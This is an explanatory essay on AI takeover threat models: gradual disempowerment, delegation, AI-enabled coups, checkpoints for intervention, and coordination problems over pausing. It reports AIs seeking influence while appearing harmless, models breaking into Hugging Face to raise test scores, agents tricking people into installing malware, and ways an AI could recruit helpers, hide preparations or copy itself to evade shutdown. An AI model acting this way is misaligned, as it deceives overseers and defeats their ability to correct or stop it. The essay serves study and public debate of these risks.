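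A botnet that size could still be a step towards takeover. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the internet, so a botnet that controlled it could threaten to shut them down unless governments obeyed. If governments gave in and could never stop obeying, that would be a takeover. But they would still have armies, police forces and engineers who could disconnect networks. The botnet would also depend on the electricity and equipment that its threats put at risk, so it would have to keep people convinced for years that it was willing to damage itself.

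Many security experts doubt that a swarm could even control the internet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that this would be nearly impossible and expensive, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, thinks persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, and would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. These views are compatible, since a swarm could do terrible damage through a few common programs while controlling only a fraction of the internet.

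Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, called an AI swarm's need for models and computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices, which cost its owner very little. A company that sells access to a model can watch for abuse and cut off access. Attackers who use an open model avoid that monitoring, but they have to pay for the computing.

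Zhou and Freeman's results, published a month later, suggest that this constraint may not apply to small models, which could run on the hijacked devices without paying anyone. But small models are also the ones that still make mistakes when they try to copy themselves. For some time, a swarm as capable as the one Amodei fears would probably need data-centre chips, whose owners can turn them off.

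## Could people lose control without being outwitted?

When a company or government puts an AI to work, it gives the AI computers, passwords and authority, so the AI doesn't have to fool landlords, banks and police as an escaped one would. Several writers think people could lose control of the future by handing over so many decisions to AIs that they can no longer take them back.

### Christiano's two endings

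Paul Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) as an alternative to the classic story of one AI that suddenly overpowers everyone. His story has two parts, which involve different kinds of AI.

In the first part, AI gets very good at achieving measurable goals. If a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice, an AI can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use trial and error to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether it has succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between what AI can do for measurable goals and for other goals. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime may end up hiding crimes and suppressing complaints. Investors may own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has an effect on the world.

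People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But that job would eventually become too complicated for them, so they would give it to AI too, with another measurable target. Many people would be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Nothing in this part of his account requires any AI to seek power. Each AI pursues a narrow target, and together they shape society more than human deliberation does.

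In the second part, some AIs do seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and these AIs have a reason to perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that seem useful and harmless. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such AIs. They would behave well until society depended so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might start a cascade of failures, and the influence-seeking AIs would stop cooperating because they had more to gain from the aftermath. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". He also described a bloodless version, in which automated forces ignore an order from military leaders.

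The bang scenario is a takeover, whereas in the whimper scenario people lose power without anyone taking over. Both involve some outwitting. In the whimper, people lose arguments to manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error. In the bang, influence-seeking AIs have to get past the people who check for them, but they can do this one inspection at a time, over years. Most people would only use these AIs as customers and wouldn't be checking them.

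### Why do institutions serve people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to show that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power. It starts by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People partly steer these systems on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But the paper argues that it matters more that the systems can't work without people. This is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

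The economy is one example. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to other jobs. This argument requires AI that can do the new jobs too, so it has to match people at nearly everything, but it doesn't have to outwit all of them combined.

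Ideas have depended on people too. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. If AI systems produce, recommend and increasingly consume most of what circulates, a belief could keep spreading even after ruining the communities that held it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting.

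Competition gives people a reason to go along with this. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to a faster rival, and a country that does so may fall behind economically and militarily. People could ask the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this makes the state more powerful. People who live on state payments have no work to withhold and contribute little tax, so their security depends on the state choosing to keep supporting them.

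### A state that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Imagine a government that cares only about its budget. It collects $80 billion a year in taxes from people and $20 billion from other sources. Schools cost it $5 billion. Without them, people would eventually earn less, and their taxes would fall by a tenth, or $8 billion. Even this government keeps the schools open, because closing them would save $5 billion but lose $8 billion in taxes.

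Now suppose AI does most of the work. People pay only $10 billion in taxes, while AI companies pay $150 billion. Closing the schools would still save $5 billion but would lose only $1 billion. The government can afford schools more easily than before, but it no longer has a financial reason to run them. A public service pays for itself only when:

taxes people pay × share of those taxes that depends on the service > cost of the service

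As people pay less tax, fewer services pass this test.

Suppose the government closes the schools and parents protest. The government has 60,000 police officers and needs 50,000 to stop the protest. If a quarter refuse to act against their neighbours, only 45,000 are left and the government has to negotiate. Obedient machines wouldn't refuse, and AI surveillance might let the government prevent the protest altogether. The parents can't achieve much by striking either, since hardly anyone needs their work.

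People can still vote, and a real government would have motives besides money. So the argument holds only if elections also lose much of their force. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen if politicians relied on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law is. Politicians would then formally make decisions they barely understood.

The nearest real cases are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil money and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, the need for educated workers helped push autocratic governments towards democracy. Oil money doesn't always make a state less responsive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its people to work and to serve in its army, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a state that didn't need its people for anything.

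### Handing over the keys

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), which gives one author's own view, applies the same idea to superintelligence. Companies give important jobs to the best AI they can get. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be among the best available, so it would probably be running parts of the economy already and wouldn't have to break into the systems it needed.

The essay compares two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other acts without checking. In the example, an unchecked trade earns $100 on average. The careful firm checks 50 trades a day and raises its average to $120, so it makes $6,000 a day. The other firm makes 5,000 trades a day and earns $500,000. Even if an unchecked mistake cost the second firm a billion dollars every eight years, the two firms would earn about the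 same overall, and the careful firm might have gone out of business long before the first mistake.

The argument applies best where speed matters and mistakes are tolerable. It's weaker for nuclear power stations, where regulators can shut down an operator that skips its checks. The essay also still ends with a superintelligence using its position against people. The AI wouldn't need cunning to get that position, but it might need a lot to keep it once people realised what was happening.

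AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) is more general. In this argument, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people give it most of the decisions where competence matters. It can also gain control of other decisions through manipulation. People then no longer control the future, which turns out badly by human standards. Only the manipulation involves outwitting anybody, and the argument could work without it if people gave away enough decisions voluntarily.

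The same page's main counterargument is that people already own software far better than they are at particular jobs, and it hasn't disempowered them. Drivers can let a satnav pick every turn and still control where they go, because they can easily tell whether they have arrived. It's much harder to tell whether an AI has run a company or a pension system well. AI Impacts quotes Ajeya Cotra's comparison with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to manage it. The child can't tell an honest applicant from a plausible thief, so a thief has to outwit only the child, however many clever people there are elsewhere.

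### How much do people already delegate?

Some of the best data comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 in which people worked with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, which is roughly how drivers use a satnav. People's share of all decisions is probably lower, because the study left out sessions that ran without a person taking part, and these make up a substantial share of use.

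People also pay little attention to some of the decisions they formally keep. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to take an action. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who saw a clearly dangerous command among the usual requests at one point in each session. Only 13.6 percent of them rejected it, whereas an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

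The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. Still, one would expect a fall from 17 to 5 percent if approval had become a habit. No AI had to deceive these people into approving the commands. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of the same problem and adds that organisations may keep a person in the process only to have someone to blame.

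In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. If its results hold up, this makes users safer, which is why delegation is hard to resist. But users did pay attention to larger choices, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. They seem to have given up control of the details much more readily than control of the goal.

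*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how people might begin to lose control over goals. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs working alone. If those teams do better work but represent human values less well, more and more important work will drift away from what people want, even though those teams still include people.

Some people may also find it harder to go back to working without AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports on three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which participants solved problems with an AI assistant that the researchers then removed without warning. On fractions, these participants solved 57 percent of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73 percent. The effect was measured on a single test, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)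 leaves open whether less practice leads to lasting loss of skill.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) finds the economic part of gradual disempowerment unconvincing, because people can own companies and computers even if nobody will pay them to work. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition between copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. People with money would also remain the main customers for culture. Since only a small fraction of people own much capital, Davidson expects power to be concentrated among a few people rather than pass to AIs.

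Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, so this answer again depends on the state. He also doubted that formal control guarantees real control. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how they are raised or spent.

Another commenter objected that English kings did not quietly drift out of power. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown after he too defied Parliament. Later kings gave up power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. The example shows that a ruler can keep a title and lose its power, but it's poor evidence that this would happen without a fight.

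Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose control if their AIs were aligned. Truthful AI advisers would warn them, and such a small group should be able to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment works is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

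One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain. They could be rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which their AI would do as it pleased. The more leaders accepted such deals, the harder it would be for others to compete without one. Nobody outwits the leaders in this scenario, because they understand the terms when they agree.

Davidson's other main objection is that a gradual process gives people time to see what is going wrong and reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a suitably strict test, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Today's reliance on coding agents falls far short of that, because a company that dislikes its agent can stop using it the same day.

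Delegation might be much harder to reverse on a larger scale. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone who does anything in the world will oppose going back. His argument assumes the AIs would resist, but human users might resist too. In MIRI's example, a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100. If it removed the AI, 100 more patients would die each week, and its managers would need very good evidence of a future danger to accept that.

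Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include many processes that make things worse but none that counteract them. People form movements, change their minds and fight over new technology, so he thinks it's implausible that a whole society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends current trends. Kulveit and colleagues do recommend forms of resistance such as taxes on AI and compulsory human oversight, but they expect competition to weaken most of them unless countries act together.

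### When people use AI to take over

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group uses AI to seize power. The AI does what the group wants, so it doesn't need to outwit them. It doesn't even need to be much cleverer than the officers and officials it replaces.

Coups normally need many helpers. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep working, and any of them may refuse or warn others. AI could remove this protection in several ways. A president could fill the army with machines that obey only the president. Employees of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to them, then sell the models to the government. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup and hack their opponents.

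Davidson finds such coups more worrying than gradual disempowerment, partly because even fewer people would end up with power. A coup would also leave people less time to respond, perhaps only a night, whereas a country might have decades to argue about its dependence on AI.

A successful coup of this kind would leave humans in charge, so it isn't an AI takeover, but almost everybody else might still permanently lose control of the future. The coup could also turn into an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust AI with the army and the police, and they couldn't ask many people to check it without risking exposure. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, it could keep the power it had seized for them, and it would have needed to deceive only the plotters.

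So it matters whom a government's AI obeys. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit suggested that if American government AIs were loyal to the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. If they were loyal to the state as an institution, officials might sign whatever the AIs produced. A technique that makes AI reliably obedient doesn't determine whom it obeys.

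### Is human weakness the real problem?

People make the crucial mistakes in most of these stories, which may suggest that AI itself isn't the danger. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, selfishness and poor foresight, which we already have good reasons to reduce. Reducing them would also remove the danger from AI, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or takeover.

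Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks could be reduced this way, but they don't accept the conclusion. Learning which failings matter most may require studying how a takeover could happen. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough, and they would probably get only one chance with a superintelligence.

They also doubt that human failings are always to blame. Several researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still make discoveries that are dangerous only in combination. A defender could reply that not foreseeing the combination is a human failing too. But then almost any harm from technology counts as human frailty, and the argument no longer helps us decide what to do differently.

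The same difficulty arises with the two investment firms. A firm may go bankrupt if it keeps checking its AI while its rival doesn't, so the firm that stops checking isn't being especially stupid or greedy. Wiser managers at one firm wouldn't solve this. Both firms would need a rule that neither could profit by breaking, and whoever wrote it would have to know which decisions are dangerous to hand over to an AI.

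## Would humanity notice the danger and act together in time?

Many sceptics accept that people are careless with AI but expect them to stop before it's too late. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that anyone can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with, but "the way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one". In 2016, when an interviewer raised the prospect of extinction, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he thought that AI does threaten humanity's existence, though he worried more about malicious people than about a superintelligence.

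The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would at first need people to supply its electricity, chips and data centres. It would therefore have a reason to keep us alive, as we have a reason to keep the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and people could change their minds many times before building one.

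### Five chances to intervene

Swoboda and colleagues combine these ideas into what they call the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence can threaten humanity, people have to pass several points:

1. They build it.
2. They give up control of the resources it needs.
3. They develop a fully automated economy.
4. They give it access to weapons of mass destruction or biological weapons.
5. They fail to shut it down when it becomes a threat.

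People can intervene at any of these five points, and one successful intervention may be enough to prevent the disaster, because the AI has to get past all five. But this shows only that people are *able* to prevent it. Concluding that we are safe also requires showing that people would use their chances.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would help much once a superintelligence exists. It could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion, and hack its way to weapons without anyone granting it access. It would probably put backup copies of itself in many places before people tried to switch it off. It might also be so deeply embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

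They find the decision whether to build a superintelligence more promising. That decision protects people only if they can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to stop everyone from building it. Both are uncertain. New models have surprised their developers, and the tools for examining a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in AI development, but none of the leading AI companies joined.

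### Does their reply assume the AI would win?

For the later checkpoints, Swoboda and colleagues infer from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence that it would probably get whatever it needed. A sceptic can fairly object that this assumes the point in dispute. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a mind does intellectual work compared with other minds, and the best mind by that measure might still be unable to break into every system, since some systems have no outside connection and some defenders have had years to prepare.

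The sceptics grant, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence might exist, so Swoboda and colleagues may assume that much. But they need separate evidence that it would beat each kind of defence, and they offer only a list of things it could try.

Most of their reply also fails if the AI is only human-level, because nobody would expect such an AI to anticipate every countermeasure. The part that depends on how much people rely on AI still holds, because people would hesitate to switch off a system that runs the power grid, however intelligent it was.

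Human-level AI also makes Pinker's advice harder to follow. It's easy to recognise that nobody should build a doomsday computer, but companies are trying to build a useful worker, and they get there gradually. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, observed that in only four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the big AI companies' software. It would be hard to say which day those companies passed a checkpoint.

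### Why eight billion people aren't one opponent

To use a checkpoint, somebody needs to know about the danger, have the authority to act, and be willing to accept what they would lose by acting. Very few people even know about the danger.

Outsiders usually learn about an incident inside an AI company only if the company tells them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents. But as Booth reported, the duty applies only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property. The Hugging Face break-in fell below these thresholds, so OpenAI could legally have kept quiet about it. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying from OpenAI and others.

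A high threshold makes sense for factories, where the worst accidents do the most visible damage, but it works poorly for an AI takeover, because a misaligned AI preparing one would try not to hurt anyone until it was ready.

Companies don't always act on what their employees know, either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

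Authority is just as concentrated, which can help. A few officials can stop a model without convincing eight billion people, as they did in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. This is some of the best evidence for the sceptics' view. However, the officials restricted access to commercial products, and a company can use a model internally for months before offering it to customers. Booth noted in July that no law governed the security of such internal use.

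Shutting down AI development would also be expensive. Roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An official who ordered a shutdown would get the blame for the losses immediately, and if the order prevented a disaster, nobody could be sure that it had.

Even people who agree about the danger may not act on it. Axios compared the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose companies A and B share a market worth $40 billion. If both pause their research or both continue, they get $20 billion each. If only one continues, it gets $35 billion and the other gets $5 billion. But each company that continues also adds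 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $100 billion. That is an expected cost of $5 billion to each company. In billions of dollars, the results are:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets 0, B gets 30 |
| **A continues** | A gets 30, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Whatever B does, A does better by continuing. It gets 30 instead of 20 if B pauses, and 10 instead of nothing if B continues. B reasons in the same way, so both continue and get 10 each, when they could have had 20 each by pausing. Nobody has outwitted them, and they both understand the situation perfectly. The rest of humanity runs the same risk of catastrophe but has no say in the decision.

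A government could change the result by fining any company that continues. A fine of more than $10 billion would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion, so the rule's effect depends on how reliably violations are caught as well as on the size of the fine.

The dilemma also depends on how much risk each company thinks it is adding. Continuing gains a company $15 billion in market share whether or not its rival pauses. If each company thought it was adding more than 15 percentage points of risk instead of 5, it would pause even if its rival didn't. So the dilemma applies to companies that are worried, but not enough to pause alone.

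### How people responded to the warnings of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

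Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it, but most of their colleagues did not sign. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff signed. But that count is from launch day, and people had many reasons not to sign besides disagreement. Soares thought the wording was far too soft. He said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the bridge would close immediately. thezvi replied that milder wording had won more signatures.

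In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, state politicians Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, though they didn't mean the agreement to replace legislation.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September, after Amodei published his first plan for pacing AI, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This weakens Swoboda and colleagues' case against expecting cooperation, which relied on the companies' refusal to pause in 2023. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding",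 but it left the companies to police themselves.

Two months later they asked again. Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases. OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first plan, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

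*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called them "regulatory capture", because big companies can afford the fixed costs and startups can't. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather make companies liable for the harm their products do. Liability can discourage ordinary accidents, but it requires a court that can still make the company pay, and after a takeover there might not be one. Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma might well ask for the same law as companies trying to shut out competitors.

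Even the people asking for a slowdown disagree about how far it should go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

OpenAI paused its model training after the July break-in, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, and the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These steps suggest that people can notice a danger within days and respond within weeks when the response is voluntary and temporary. By early December, though, neither the companies nor Congress had agreed on a slowdown that would bind unwilling companies.

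The warnings were also unusually clear. The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a higher test score, and they left enough traces for investigators to reconstruct what they did. An AI preparing for something larger would have more reason to be careful. Still, clumsier models will probably come first, and people can use what those models do wrong to prepare for better ones.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

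If people stay divided, a misaligned AI might not have to fight all of them, because some might fight on its side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, drew this lesson from history in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), where he argued that a conqueror doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire had about 6 million inhabitants, according to Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025). Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own capital but lost the city when its people rebelled. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. So at least 98 percent of the army that took the city was not Spanish. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

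Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He promised to come in peace, captured the emperor at their meeting, and ruled through him and later through puppets. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He too depended on local allies.

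Kokotajlo thinks these men had somewhat better technology than their opponents and were somewhat better at strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more experience of conquest. An AI with a similar lead wouldn't need miraculous weapons or the ability to talk anybody into anything. He suggests imagining a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

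Some readers objected that diseases from Europe were the main reason the conquests succeeded. They argued that if smallpox kills much of a population, it can also destroy the chain of command, leaving the state unable to fight as one. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had already seized the emperor and been driven out of the capital, that it killed his allies as well, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. For a time he added that his conclusion might hold only during "chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this caveat after reading three history books. The caveat still seems worth keeping for Pizarro, who arrived when the Incas had just been fighting one another.

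The Spanish may also have had a larger lead in weapons than Kokotajlo allows. The Aztecs and Incas had never faced steel armour, guns or cavalry, and European armies had taken centuries to learn how infantry could stop a cavalry charge. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, but this can't be tested. Afonso had the smallest advantage in weapons, and his enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did, so he is the best example of winning with a small lead. However, he also had the most limited goal, because he took ports and left the empires behind them standing.

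Kokotajlo's three cases show that small forces sometimes won astonishing victories, but not how often. He denies that he simply picked the winners, arguing that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe in one period can hardly be a coincidence. Before he found Afonso, he also predicted that a third case would exist. But a search for successful conquests leaves out the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida eight years later, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

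The analogy is more useful for explaining why divided people lose. It made sense for the Aztecs' enemies to join Cortés, since they had an old rival to defeat and couldn't have known what Spanish rule would be like. People today have heard many warnings about AI takeover, so they might be more suspicious of an AI that offered help. But a government losing a war might accept the offer anyway. The conquistadors also brought their own soldiers and swords, whereas an AI without robots would depend on its allies for nearly all its physical strength. Those allies could therefore abandon it more easily than Cortés's allies could abandon him, at least at first.

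### Could an AI talk people into helping?

Researchers have measured how well AI changes people's minds, though mostly on ordinary political questions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest such experiments in Science in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Training a model to persuade made more difference than using a bigger model or tailoring its arguments to each person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

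Views about politicians were harder to shift. In a study published in Nature the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

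Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came a little closer to testing influence over behaviour. About 1,200 people took part in an experiment in which a person or an AI tried to steer quiz takers towards particular answers, some right and some wrong. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn money for persuading them. Quiz takers still followed the AI's suggestions about 8 percentage points more often than the humans'.

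To gain human allies, an AI has to find people who will do something risky, perhaps for months, and keep quiet about it. That is a much bigger commitment than moving 16 points on a question about taxes after a short chat.

But average effects can also understate the danger, because an AI wouldn't have to recruit the average person. In 1757 the East India Company won the Battle of Plassey, and with it control of Bengal, largely because one of the opposing commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to change sides. If one person in ten thousand would help an AI, it could find a hundred helpers among a million people. But unless it guessed correctly whom to ask, it would also have to approach the other 999,900, any of whom could report it.

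Amodei points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AIs could pay people to do what they want in the physical world, so an AI might not have to change anyone's opinions. A courier or an electrician doesn't need to share a customer's goals, or even know who the customer is. AIs could also deceive people. Bores and colleagues mention recent reports of AI agents trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

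The most useful person for an AI to influence might be the official who decides whether to shut it down. If the evidence is unclear and a shutdown would cost billions, a few plausible arguments for waiting another week might be enough, even if the official never sides with the AI.

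## Does superior intelligence overcome physical limits?

Even with human helpers, an AI trying to take over would have to move materials, keep machines running and cope with events that nobody can predict. People who expect it to succeed anyway often compare it to a chess champion. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, uses the example of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the history of chess. You can predict that Carlsen will beat you even though you can't predict his moves, which you could do reliably only if you played as well as he does.

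You can even put a number on it. Carlsen's rating is about 2,840, and a decent club player's might be 1,600. The standard rating formula gives the club player an expected score per game of:

1 / (1 + 10^((2840 − 1600) / 400)) ≈ 0.0008

That is about one point in every 1,260 games. Calculating it takes no knowledge of openings or endgames, but it depends on a rating that Carlsen earned by playing thousands of games under the same rules. No AI has a track record of taking over the world, so anyone who uses the analogy has to show that the world is the kind of contest in which the better player wins.

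### When does the better player win?

AISafety.info accepts that its argument works only if there is a large and complex space of strategies. Noughts and crosses is too simple, since a child who has learned the right replies will draw every game, even against Carlsen or a superintelligence. AISafety.info thinks the real world is easily complex enough, because an AI could earn money, persuade people, break into computers, copy itself, develop new technology, and combine all of these. Its example of earning money is Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without having to show that he was human.

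The better player also needs enough resources to win. In chess, a beginner with a king and a queen can learn one simple technique that beats Carlsen if he has only a king, whatever he does. AISafety.info claims that people would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if the numbers were equal, because people are smarter. That is true of people who bring weapons and vehicles, but an unarmed person locked in a chimpanzee enclosure would be in serious trouble. Likewise, an AI on a single computer that its owners can unplug has very few resources, while an AI that already runs factories has many.

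Luck matters too. Suppose the better side has a 55 percent chance of winning each round of a contest. Its chance of winning the majority is about 84 percent over 101 rounds and more than 99.9 percent over 1,001. So a small advantage in skill becomes almost decisive if the better side can play many rounds and survive the ones it loses. Trading on financial markets is a bit like this, but people might shut an AI down after one failed open attempt to seize power. An AI that understood this would prefer to build up its position through many small gambles, and would put off an open attempt until it was very unlikely to fail.

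Chess meets these conditions unusually well, since the players start with equal pieces and the game involves no chance. Even in chess, an organised crowd gave Kasparov far more trouble than any of its members could have given him alone.

### What Kaveh and Marcus think is missing

Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, doesn't dispute that superintelligence is possible. He objects to the accounts of how it would cause human extinction. In his experience, these scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and then cover the deaths of eight billion people in two or three vague paragraphs. He thinks their writers treat the physical world like a computer that can be hacked.

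He says the scenarios assume that a superintelligence could duplicate global supply chains overnight, predict the unpredictable, and carry out a synchronised worldwide attack without anyone detecting the preparations. The supply chains are his best example, because an AI can copy a program in seconds but can't copy a steel mill without ore, ships, furnaces and a good deal of time. A cleverer plan might need fewer ships, but those ships would still take time to cross the ocean.

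Intelligence helps more with secrecy, but a large operation is very hard to keep secret. Suppose an attack needs preparations in 100 places, and each has a 99 percent chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others. The chance that all of them go unnoticed is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the AI cuts the risk of being noticed in each place from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, that chance rises to about 90 percent. A superintelligence might be that careful, but its success would also depend partly on how careful its helpers were.

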